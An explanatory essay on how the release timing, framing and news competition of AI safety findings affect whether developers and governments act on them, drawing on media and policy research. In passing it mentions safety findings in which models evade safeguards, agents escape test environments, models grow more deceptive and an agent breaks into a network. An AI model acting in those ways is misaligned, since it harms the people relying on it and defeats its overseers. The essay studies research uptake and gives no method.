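# How the timing and framing of AI safety research affect whether it is acted on

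## How a safety finding reaches the people who can act on it

AI safety researchers study how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. They might find that a model helps with a dangerous task its developer expected it to refuse, or that a safeguard fails under a particular attack. The researcher who discovers such a problem can seldom fix it. The developer can change the model, add a safeguard or restrict access, and a government can require such changes, so one of them has to learn of the finding before it leads to any change.

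Much of what outsiders know about AI models comes from the companies that build them. Developers usually publish a system card at launch, which reports the model's tests and risks. These reports vary in detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three of the fullest, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to see which parts of their testing methods the companies described and which they left out. Outside organizations also test models, in what are called third-party evaluations. METR, a nonprofit, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with the company in September 2026, but tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 with no company involvement, according to the list it keeps alongside its guide *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

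Governments test AI systems themselves, academics write papers, and campaign groups publish scorecards and open letters. The UK's AI Security Institute exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are (*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*), and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* made two years of test results public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a campaign group's scorecard, describes each company's progress and includes recommendations for each. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). The reports came from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, roughly eleven a month, not counting anything the companies wrote about themselves.

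### Release, timing, framing and uptake

Release means making a finding public in any form. Timing is the choice of when to release it relative to other news, a company's product launches and scheduled political decisions, and whether to tell some people before others. Framing is the choice of which aspect of the finding to stress, and in what words, without changing the finding itself. For example, "the model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests" and "the model complied with 3 of 100 harmful requests" are two framings of the same result, but "the model usually complied" is a false report of it.

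Uptake is a documented change in what a company or government does, decides or formally considers because of a finding. Attention, belief and stated support tend to come before uptake and are easily confused with it. Suppose a university team shows that a model's safety filter fails when users write in a rare language. The paper gets attention when newspapers cover it and engineers download it. An official who reads it and accepts that the filter fails believes the finding. A legislator who tells an interviewer that companies ought to fix such flaws is stating support. Uptake, as used here, requires action, such as the company retraining the filter or a regulator opening a formal inquiry in response. A study that measures only attention, belief or stated support does not establish uptake.

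Action is also the hardest of the four to observe. The Belfer Center team counted a company response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation and credited the finding, so the count would leave out any flaw a company fixed quietly. Of 179 significant-risk findings, 154 did not meet this standard. The team counted policy uptake separately.

Policy citations can miss research that reached policymakers before it was published, as a case from health research shows. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* (Tunn, Alderdice and colleagues, 2025) traced policy citations of 110 articles from a British research unit on maternal and newborn health. One of the unit's projects had found that the recommended six-week check for new mothers was unevenly provided in England, and the researchers told NHS England in an unpublished report. A 2019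 agreement added the check to the family doctors' contract with £12 million of extra funding, and the requirement took effect in 2020. The journal article appeared online in September 2021, and the citation databases show no policy document that cites it. Citation counts can also overstate an article's influence. Of the 188 documents in the team's first search, 14 mentioned an article only in a list of evidence they had excluded.

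The words "because of a finding" can also mislead, since research is used in different ways. Scholars who study this distinguish instrumental use, where a finding changes a decision, from conceptual use, where it changes how people understand an issue, and symbolic use, where people cite it to justify a view they already hold. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) sets out all three. If a minister quotes an AI evaluation to support a bill that was already drafted, the use is symbolic, and the bill is not evidence that anyone acted on the evaluation.

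### The chain from release to action

For a finding to change a decision, the person making the decision must normally notice it, understand it, believe it, judge it relevant to a decision now at hand, and then act. The idea of a chain comes from the psychologist William McGuire, whose model of persuasion health campaigners have used for decades. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a planning paper for an American children's exercise campaign, draws the practical lesson that some of the audience drops out at every stage. The chance of uptake is then a product:

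P(uptake) = P(noticed) × P(understood | noticed) × P(believed | understood) × P(relevant | believed) × P(acted on | relevant)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition assumes all the earlier ones. The following table uses invented numbers for one official and one finding in three cases: a starting case, one with twice the press coverage, and one with the original coverage but a relevant decision pending.

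| Link (invented numbers) | Starting case | Twice the coverage | Decision pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Understood | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Believed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judged relevant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Acted on | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of uptake | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

Doubling the coverage raises the chance that the official notices from 0.40 to 0.64. This assumes that each half independently has a 0.40 chance of being noticed, so the chance of missing both is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. The chance of uptake rises by half a percentage point. Even coverage that no official could miss would raise it only to about 2.3%, because nine times out of ten an official who has read, understood and believed the finding has no decision to apply it to. A pending decision raises the chance of uptake more than added coverage does, even with no extra publicity.

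The share of people lost between hearing a message and acting on it differs from step to step. Davies, Pescud and colleagues (2025), in *Good Arts, Good Mental Health*, surveyed 661 Western Australians after a campaign that promoted the arts for mental wellbeing. Of these, 157 had come across the message, of whom 77 could explain it. Of those 77, 75 agreed with it, and 54 of those who agreed said it made them think of doing something about it. Those 54 were 8% of the sample, and the figure counts intentions, not actions. The online questionnaire also explained the message to everyone before the questions about agreement and intention, which probably inflated the figures for both. After seeing the explanation, 42% of all 661 respondents expressed an intention to act.

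The gap between 8% and 42% matters when interpreting experiments on wording, because most of them put the message in front of the participant. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, calls this "forced exposure" and points out that it skips the step that all the others depend on.

Landry and colleagues came closer to measuring the path of a research finding by surveying 1,229 Canadian social scientists in 1998 about what had become of their recent work. Of these, 868 had at least sometimes passed results to practitioners, 800 reported that practitioners had read and understood them, 630 that practitioners had cited them, 534 that someone had tried to adopt them, 460 that they had influenced a decision, and 412 that they had led to an application. The researchers' own efforts to spread their results, such as meeting with users, predicted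 whether the results reached practitioners and whether practitioners cited them, but none of the later steps. Users' receptivity, an index covering relevance, credibility and timing, predicted every step except the last. The scholars were reporting their own influence, and the share reporting applications, a third, seems high. The pattern still fits the arithmetic above, with publicity mainly affecting the early steps and the recipient's situation mattering well beyond them.

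Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) observe in *From awareness to behaviour* that campaigners often use hierarchies like this model but have rarely tested them. The strength of the links can also depend on the coverage. Heavy coverage can make a minister feel that a decision is due, and lurid coverage can make an engineer less inclined to believe the result. A company may even patch a flaw to end bad press without believing the flaw is serious, so that the finding skips a link. If that happens often, the table understates the effect publicity can have.

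### What companies and policymakers need

The same report can stall at one stage in an AI company and at another in a government department. A company is usually making a decision about a particular model. According to a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, when a model crosses a set capability threshold, the developer applies safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment. An outside finding bears on that decision if the company's engineers can reproduce the failure on the version they are about to ship.

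Developers need more detail to act on a safety finding than most readers would want. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes that evaluators submit standardised flaw reports, as security researchers do for software, and that companies set up programmes to receive the reports and protect the senders from legal action. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists the context a reader needs to weigh an evaluation: who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Without this context, a developer can easily justify dismissing a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A company whose model now works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, can fairly object that such an evaluation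 did not test what its product does.

Policymakers usually cannot rerun a test, so they have to decide whom to trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that people outside the leading developers lack reliable ways to check the developers' safety claims. When a company disputes an evaluator's result, an official may have no way to tell who is right, and so may not believe the result enough to act on it. An official who does believe it still needs a way to act that is within the office's powers and currently available, such as a clause in a bill, a condition in a contract or a budget line. These opportunities, which political scientists call policy windows, can be short.

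The postnatal-check research had this advantage from the start, because NHS England had asked for it and there was a doctors' contract to write it into. Among the unit's articles that were cited in policy, the median time from publication to citation was 183 weeks, about three and a half years. More than half of the articles had no detectable policy citation. Tunn and colleagues list a mismatch between research and policy timetables among the possible reasons, though they cannot test this with their data. One success in English maternity care is weak evidence for a claim about AI regulators, but the claim is at least plausible, since an AI model may have been superseded several times in 183 weeks.

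### Why coverage and action can go together without one causing the other

A serious flaw in an AI system is likely to attract reporters, and the company may fix it because it is serious, with or without the coverage. The most widely covered safety findings could therefore be followed by the most changes even if coverage had no effect. Statisticians call this confounding, when a third factor, here the importance of the finding, affects both coverage and change. The bias can also run the other way. If researchers go to the press mainly after a company has ignored them in private, coverage will be associated with inaction even where it helps.

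Journalists do not select findings on scientific quality alone, so comparing findings of equal quality does not remove the problem. *Media Coverage of Medical Journals* found that newspapers favoured observational studies over randomised trials, even though randomised trials are the stronger design.

A randomised trial avoids confounding by letting chance decide which findings get publicity. The promoted and unpromoted findings are then equally important on average, and any later difference beyond what luck would produce comes from the promotion. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, did this with papers in ecology and related fields. Eleven scientists with large followings each took one journal and, in each of ten rounds, tweeted one of five randomly drawn recent articles. In the five journals with download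 data, readers downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the tweeted articles had 105% more tweets but only 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database. Chance alone would produce citation gaps that large more than 15 times in 100.

A second trial, *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, randomised 162 articles and found the same pattern as the first. Promoted articles had a median attention score of 4, compared with 1 for the others, but citations did not differ significantly after a year. Neither trial rules out a modest effect on citations.

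In a natural experiment, chance or an outside event does the randomising for the researcher. A newspaper strike provided a famous example. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, compared medical articles from 1979 that the *New York Times* had covered with uncovered articles from the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The covered articles drew 73% more scientific citations in the first year (UCSD, 1991). The newspaper's editors might simply have been good at spotting important work. But during a strike of about three months in 1978, they kept choosing articles for an edition that staff prepared for the record but never put on sale, so the public did not read about them. If good selection explained the gap, these articles should have gained extra citations too. Phillips concluded from the strike data that selection was not the explanation.

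The strike and the Twitter trials do not contradict each other, because a leading newspaper in the 1970s reached far more doctors than a tweet with an average of 3,000 views reaches ecologists. Together, they suggest that publicity carries some findings further but not others. Natural experiments like the strike are also rare. *How do the media report cancer research?* looked for a similar effect of BBC coverage and acknowledged that, without a strike, it is difficult to know how often researchers would have cited the papers anyway.

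In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) randomised the timing of news stories. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part, and small groups of these outlets published stories on an agreed subject in a randomly chosen week. Social media discussion of the wider policy area rose over the week by about 63% of a normal day's volume. This is sound evidence that news coverage causes public discussion, but the experiments do not show whether any official believed the stories or acted on them.

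Both methods have too few cases to work with when applied to AI safety findings. Ecology journals publish thousands of interchangeable papers, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models and only a few governments can regulate them. A research group with one alarming result about one model will also not decide at random whether to publicise it.

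## Competition with other news

News outlets have limited space, airtime and reporters, so on a busy day editors drop stories that they would have run on a quieter one. Media researchers call this crowding out. It can stop good and bad research alike at the first step between release and action, which is being noticed. It also gives researchers a recurring natural experiment, because big stories break every few weeks, whereas the newspaper strike of 1978 happened only once.

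In a simple model, an editor runs a story if its news value exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises with news pressure:

v > a + b × p

Here v is the story's value to the outlet's audience, p is the news pressure that day, a is the threshold when there is no other news, and b is how much each unit of pressure raises the threshold. In an invented example, a is 2, b is 0.5, and pressure is the number of minutes the evening news spends on its top three stories. An AI evaluation report with a news value of 6 makes the programme on a quiet day, when the top three stories take 5 minutes and the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. The same report is left out on a busy day, when those stories take 14 minutes and the threshold is 9.

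The choice between these two days matters only for findings with a value between 4.5 and 9, because a report above that range would run on either day and one below it would run on neither. Real editors disagree about what is newsworthy, so a busy day lowers a story's chances but doesn't rule it out.

### Television news and disaster relief

The best evidence that competing news can change what a government does comes from disaster relief. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) studies 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. It begins with two storms in India. The first killed about 250 people when there was little other breaking news. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American aid. The second killed a reported 278 people in May 1999, on the day a student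 shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm, whose victims received no US government relief.

Two storms could differ for many reasons, so the economists looked for the same pattern across the whole sample. As a form of uptake, they measured whether the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, part of the US aid agency, sent relief. The office responded to 19% of the disasters, and the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN covered about 10%.

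Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than those that did not. Much of that gap exists because deadlier disasters are more likely to receive both news coverage and relief. Controlling for the numbers killed and affected reduces the gap to between 13 and 16 points, but some confounding remains because some of the suffering that influences editors and officials is not recorded in any statistic.

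Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two measures of competing news that are unrelated to how severe a disaster is. One was whether the disaster happened around the time of an Olympic Games. Organisers set the dates years ahead, and the Games don't affect a disaster's severity. The Games also take up a lot of airtime, with an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day on the network news. Elections would have been a poor choice because they affect politicians directly.

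The other measure was news pressure, the number of minutes that a typical network gave to its first three news segments, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in October 1995, those segments averaged 16.5 minutes of a half-hour broadcast, and NBC covered nothing else. The comparisons controlled for country, type of disaster, year and month. The economists also confirmed that neither measure was related to the number of people killed or affected.

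An extra 2.4 minutes spent on the top three news segments lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Olympics was 5 points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. These are large changes, since only a tenth of disasters are covered and a fifth receive relief. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster at the highest news pressure in the sample needed almost six times as many deaths as one at the lowest.

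If other news affects relief only by displacing coverage, the effect of coverage on relief is the loss of relief divided by the loss of coverage. For news pressure, this is 3 points divided by 4, or an effect of about 75 percentage points. Combining both measures and adjusting for the severity of the disaster gives an estimate of 68 percentage points, with a wide margin of error whose lower end is roughly 18 points.

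This figure applies only to disasters that make the news when little else is happening but not otherwise. Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect across all disasters is unlikely to exceed 16 points. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have drawn aid without any news coverage, and many landslides are too small to draw aid even if they are covered.

Another possible explanation is that a major scandal or crisis distracts the officials themselves, who then neglect a flood whether or not it is on television. To test this, the economists removed the third of each year's observations with the highest news pressure. An official is unlikely to declare a disaster just because there is little other news, so any effect that remains in the quieter periods probably comes from coverage. The estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, although it became much less precise. Leaving out the four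 most politically charged summer Games also made little difference. The study cannot show why coverage mattered. Officials may have responded to public pressure, looked for good publicity, or taken the broadcast as a sign that Americans cared.

The result probably overstates what coverage could do for an AI safety finding. The ambassador in India could declare a disaster within days, and a declaration initially committed at most $25,000. An official who reads that a model evades its safeguards may have no such decision to make and no power to act. However, Eisensee and Strömberg suspect that news influences foreign policy more than domestic policy, because people have less direct knowledge of events abroad. Most people also have no direct knowledge of how the most advanced AI models behave in safety tests, so in this respect AI may be closer to foreign policy.

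Some kinds of disaster get less news coverage than others even when they kill far more people. A food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of network coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar imbalance in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received heavy foreign coverage, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures received less. If editors treat AI the same way, other news will displace a report that dangerous capabilities are rising slowly more easily than a report that an AI agent broke into a company's network.

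### Choosing a busy day on purpose

People who want less coverage of their actions can act when other news is likely to crowd it out. The economists Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya tested whether the Israeli military did this between 2001 and 2011 by comparing the dates of its attacks in Gaza and the West Bank with American political and sports calendars. According to *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017), Israel attacked on 53.2% of the days just before major American events, such as presidential inaugurations, and on 38.7% of other days. The number of victims per day was about 1.5 times as high around these events. The researchers found no such pattern in Palestinian attacks.

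The details suggest planning more than coincidence. Attacks coincided only with predictable events. The pattern held for operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and so bring bad publicity, but not for targeted killings, which the army regarded as too urgent to postpone. The major events also filled the news on the day after an attack, when coverage would do the most damage. Reports on the day of an attack and on the day after were equally likely to give the number of victims, but next-day reports were much more likely to show funerals and interview relatives.

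Governments have used the same tactic with documents. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, a British government adviser, suggested in a memo that colleagues use the day to release anything they wanted "to bury".

An AI developer could also choose to publish a system card on a busy news day. An army's behaviour is not evidence that developers do this, but the possibility complicates any study of their releases. If companies did save their worst results for busy days, those results would get little coverage partly because of competing news and partly because of how the companies presented them. A simple comparison of busy and quiet days could not separate the two effects.

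### How quickly attention fades

A release that gets past the threshold does not hold attention for long. The experiment by King and colleagues, which showed that news stories cause public discussion, also measured how long the discussion lasts. In each of 35 trials, the researchers picked two consecutive weeks they expected to be alike. They flipped a coin to choose the week when two to five outlets would publish their stories on a policy area such as immigration or climate, and used the other week as the comparison.

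Social media posts about the policy area rose by 19% on the first day, but the effect shrank to about zero by the sixth. Page views of the articles fell by 96% over the same period. Over the week, the articles prompted about 13,000 extra posts, and the balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view taken in the articles.

The researchers avoided running these trials in weeks when a relevant event was scheduled. For example, they would not have run a trial on immigration if the president was about to give a speech on it. The trials therefore do not show how much discussion the same stories would have caused during a crisis. The team also looked informally at a *New York Times* story on fracking and drinking water, which appeared when little else about water was in the news. Discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day, but this is a single, hand-picked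 example.

The rate of reader comments falls even faster. Medo, Mariani and Lü (2021), in *The simple regularities in the dynamics of online news impact*, analysed the most heavily commented articles on the BBC and *New York Times* websites. Over an article's first ten hours, the rate of new comments fell roughly exponentially, halving about every three and a half hours at the BBC and every two hours and 40 minutes at the *Times*.

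Public attention also seems to move on faster than it used to. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, examined the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter in each hour. In 2013 a hashtag stayed in this group for an average of 17.5 hours, and in 2016 for 11.9. The average peak was about as high as before, but topics reached it sooner and fell away sooner. The researchers explain this with a model in which topics compete for a fixed supply of attention. In simplified form:

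growth rate of a topic = r × (1 − s × recent posts on this topic − c × current posts on other topics)

The first term, r, is how fast people copy what others are posting about. The second is boredom. The more people have recently read about a topic, the less they want to post about it, and s sets how strong this effect is. The third is competition from other topics, with strength c. When people write and read posts faster, r and s rise together. Topics then gain attention faster and lose it sooner, but the height of the peak stays the same, as it did on Twitter.

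Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found similar changes in film ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit discussions, but almost none in scientific citations or visits to Wikipedia. Specialists may therefore keep using a finding long after the public has lost interest. That matters because policy is slow. The British maternity studies, for example, typically reached policy documents years after any burst of news coverage would have ended.

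None of these studies compared publishing one large report with publishing a series of small ones, but in the threshold model a series is less likely to go entirely uncovered if each finding is strong enough to make the news in an ordinary week. Suppose that one week in five is so busy that no safety finding gets covered. A single large report then has a 20% chance of getting no coverage. If a research group instead publishes three such findings months apart, the chance that none gets covered is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. On average, four fifths of the releases get covered either way.

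The advantage disappears if dividing the report makes each part too minor. Suppose each third would get covered only in the quietest 20% of weeks. The chance that at least one gets covered is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 49%, compared with 80% for the whole report. The boredom term in the attention model also counts against releases that come close together and repeat each other. A series makes more sense for a group with several separate findings than for a group dividing up a single finding.

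Some competing news is predictable, so a group that can choose its release date can avoid an election or the opening of the Olympics. The weekday seems to matter less. *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research* (Fuoco, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2023) found no statistically significant difference in media attention between days of the week.

### Two reports that met a bigger story

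On 28 February 2022, the fifth day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first major report on the impacts of climate change since 2014. Covering Climate Now's article *Covering the New UN Climate Report Amid War in Ukraine*, written before the release, warned that the report would have to compete with the invasion for space in the news.

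In *National TV news' coverage of the latest IPCC report*, Media Matters, a progressive American media watchdog, counted 15 minutes of coverage of the February 2022 report on its day of release across the news programmes of ABC, CBS, NBC, PBS and CNN. *Right-wing media have been uncharacteristically quiet on the IPCC report* (MacDonald, 2021) found that CNN and MSNBC alone gave 99 minutes in one day to the panel's previous report, on the physical science of climate change, released in August 2021. The two counts cover different channels, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide, but Media Matters also describes a dramatic drop between the two reports. MeCCO, a media observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder, reported that the invasion of Ukraine limited print coverage of the February report too.

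Newsrooms were short of reporters as well as airtime. The Reuters Institute's *As an oil-funded war ravages Ukraine, climate coverage struggles* (2022) includes journalists' accounts of the week. Patryk Strzałkowski, a climate reporter at the Polish site Gazeta.pl, wrote about the report during a night shift while also covering the war live. The Czech outlet Aktuálně had a foreign desk of four people, one of whom was trying to get out of Ukraine. In South Africa, the *Daily Maverick* asked some of its full-time climate reporters to write about the invasion. Crowding out still happens online because a website can always add another page but needs someone to write it.

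The war is a likely cause of the drop in coverage, but this case cannot prove it or show how much attention the February 2022 report lost. The August report covered a different subject and might have attracted more coverage in any week. The climate news outlet Drilled attributes the heavy coverage of a 2018 IPCC report to unusually stark warnings from scientists as well as to a calmer news cycle. It also describes thin coverage of the panel's April 2022 report, which was released after a delay.

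The case is even weaker evidence about whether research is acted on. Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed the climate report out of the news, but it also gave governments a new reason to use less fossil fuel, because they depended on Russian oil and gas. In the week the report was released, Germany promised to speed up its move to renewable energy, and a Finnish journalist told the Reuters Institute that politicians who had opposed green energy were now supporting it. A simple comparison would therefore link low coverage with more action.

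The nearest equivalent in AI safety is the first *International AI Safety Report*, in which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the evidence. It came out on 29 January 2025, timed for an AI summit in Paris the following month. Two days earlier, investors alarmed by a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had sold technology shares, and the chip maker Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

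It is unclear from these dates whether the report lost coverage. The market shock kept technology reporters busy, as the war had kept climate reporters busy, which would have raised the threshold for covering the report. But the shock was also a story about AI, so it may have made editors more interested in a report on what such models can do. Eisensee and Strömberg found a similar effect among disasters: networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. To tell which effect was larger in January 2025, a researcher would need a count of the report's coverage and a good estimate of what it would have received in an ordinary week.

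Even that would not show whether the timing reduced the report's influence on governments. DeepSeek's success could have persuaded ministers that their countries were falling behind in AI and made them less willing to regulate it, however much press coverage the safety report received.

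## Timing a release to political decisions

An official may notice a safety finding on a quiet news day but have no decision to apply it to. Political scientists have studied when such decisions come up, mostly in health, transport, disaster and environmental policy. Their work implies that a release date has to suit the political calendar as well as the news.

### Policy windows

The best-known account of how timing affects policy decisions comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy for a book published in 1984. According to *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), Kingdon described three "streams" that run through a government at the same time, mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, analysts and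 experts develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment coincide, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

A finding that an AI model is dangerous only identifies a problem. On Kingdon's account, even a sound finding will go unused if nobody has drafted a rule or nobody in power wants one. By the same account, the proposal has to exist before the problem gets attention, because attention usually moves on before anyone can design a good one. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's description of successful advocates, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

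Rose, Mukherjee and colleagues describe an unusually well-timed British report in *Policy windows for the environment*. In 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended taking lead out of petrol. The Commission avoided the disputed question of how far lead damaged people's health and argued that industry and drivers could switch at an acceptable cost, so there was no need to run the risk. The government used the report in the House of Commons less than an hour after publication and acted on the recommendation within months. Ministers could hardly have read, debated and accepted the report in an hour, so they were probably ready to act before it came out.

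Some policy windows are predictable, such as the renewal of a law or a scheduled meeting of an international convention, while others open without warning, as one did when the Zika virus spread. Rose and colleagues advise researchers to watch for coming windows, respond quickly when one opens, frame their work to suit it, and keep going when none is open. They illustrate this advice with success stories, which do not show how often well-prepared researchers fail.

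Getting onto the agenda is also only one step toward a decision. Signé describes later work that separates an agenda window, in which a problem and a proposal come together, from a decision window, in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt the proposal. A demonstration that a model evades its safeguards could help open the agenda window. Months later, legislators bargaining over a bill would have more use for evidence on whether a particular testing requirement works and what it costs.

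Kingdon's account is hard to test, because scholars usually identify a window after the fact, when they can infer whether it was open from whether a law passed. Some researchers have proposed indicators that could be measured in advance, such as the cost of a proposal and the strength of organised opposition. Without such indicators, the theory is more useful for identifying what a finding needs than for predicting when it will be used.

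### Focusing events

A disaster can open an unplanned policy window. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition of a focusing event, which is narrower than Kingdon's. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, it must cause harm or reveal possible future harm to a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events, because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will draw.

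The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. American school shootings also draw intense attention but have seldom changed policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues, rival groups rush to promote their own account of the problem and crowd out the others. An event is more likely to create an opportunity for policy change when the public already cares about the issue, the cause is clear, and organised groups are ready to use the event. A single event is usually not enough, and these opportunities tend to arise after experience with a problem has built up.

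Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that in the weeks after an event, advocates of change hurry to attach their proposal to it while people are alarmed, and opponents try to slow the process until the drawbacks of acting become clear. The paper, a conference draft, revises the theory, whose earlier version Birkland now considers too mechanical. Events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but they don't guarantee change.

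If Birkland is right, an ignored finding can become useful overnight if an event makes it relevant and someone is ready to take it to officials. This helps research on sudden failures more than research on gradual trends. An experiment showing that agents can escape from a test environment describes something that could happen on a particular day to a particular victim. A report that models are getting steadily better at deception is more like the accumulating statistics through which, according to DeLeo and colleagues, public health problems usually reach the agenda. That route is slower, although statistics that worsen very quickly can have much the same effect as a sudden event.

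*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter posts about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 posts by members of the US Congress. When the public talked more about AI in general or about its economic benefits, members of Congress later did too. The same pattern did not appear for talk about AI's ethical and social risks, a category that included safety. The analysis doesn't establish that public attention caused the later attention in Congress, and it didn't measure whether members acted on research. The data also predate ChatGPT, so the relationship may have changed.

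### What studies of timeliness measure

Researchers and officials often cite timing as a reason evidence goes unused. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies of policymaking, mostly on health. Timing or lack of opportunity appeared as a barrier in 42 of them, behind poor access to research (63) and unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings (54). Good timing appeared as a facilitator in 24, well behind collaboration between researchers and policymakers (49).

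These counts show how many studies mention a factor, not how much it matters. Most of the studies reported what people perceived or remembered. Only 14 used documentary proof of how evidence was used, and 11 used direct observation. Researchers often outnumbered policymakers among those questioned, and a scientist whose work a ministry ignored may prefer to blame the timing rather than the work. The Canadian survey by Landry and colleagues has the same weakness because it also relied on scholars' own reports.

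Timeliness is hard to measure, as one attempt to predict policy citations statistically shows. In *The impact of research on health education/health literacy on policymaking*, Vílchez-Román, Paucar-Caceres and Quispe-Prieto (2024) found 214 articles from Latin America and the Caribbean, 29 of which had been cited in policy documents. They defined timing as the number of months between an article's publication and its first policy citation. Articles that waited longer collected more citations, about 1.35% more for each extra month, which does not support the paper's advice that researchers should publish promptly. The measure also does not record whether an article came out before the decision it could have informed.

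### A trial with Brazilian mayors

Randomised trials give much better evidence that research can change policy when it reaches someone able to act. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association of local governments. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable power over local policy, so many can act on a finding without persuading anyone else.

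The first experiment tested whether 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities wanted research and believed it. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of a real study in exchange for lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, officials would give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter of officials did not change theirs.

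A simple formula describes this change of mind:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × study result

Here w is the weight the official gives to the study. If a study's precision depends only on its sample size, a perfectly rational reader should increase the ratio w / (1 − w) in proportion to the number of participants. One American study in the experiment was about 38 times as large as another, but the officials' ratio for it was only 5.4 times as high. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but by less than this standard requires. The experiment cannot show whether they trusted small studies too much or large ones too little.

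The second experiment measured the effect on policy. In October and November 2016, the confederation held a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, who would start four-year terms in January. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters, which had made people more likely to pay on time in several trials. A local instructor presented the evidence, showed a sample letter and handed out a short summary. The session was attended by 37.9% of the invited mayors and fewer than 1% of the others.

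Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had received invitations, and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by 10.3 percentage points.

Mayors who chose to attend may have been keener on tax collection anyway, so comparing attenders with everyone else would mislead. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones and divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in attendance, much as Eisensee and Strömberg divided lost relief by lost news coverage. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% range from about zero to 21 points. But the results were almost the same when only tax officials answered, and they had less reason than the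 mayors to exaggerate. The officials' beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate, so the information had spread within the town halls.

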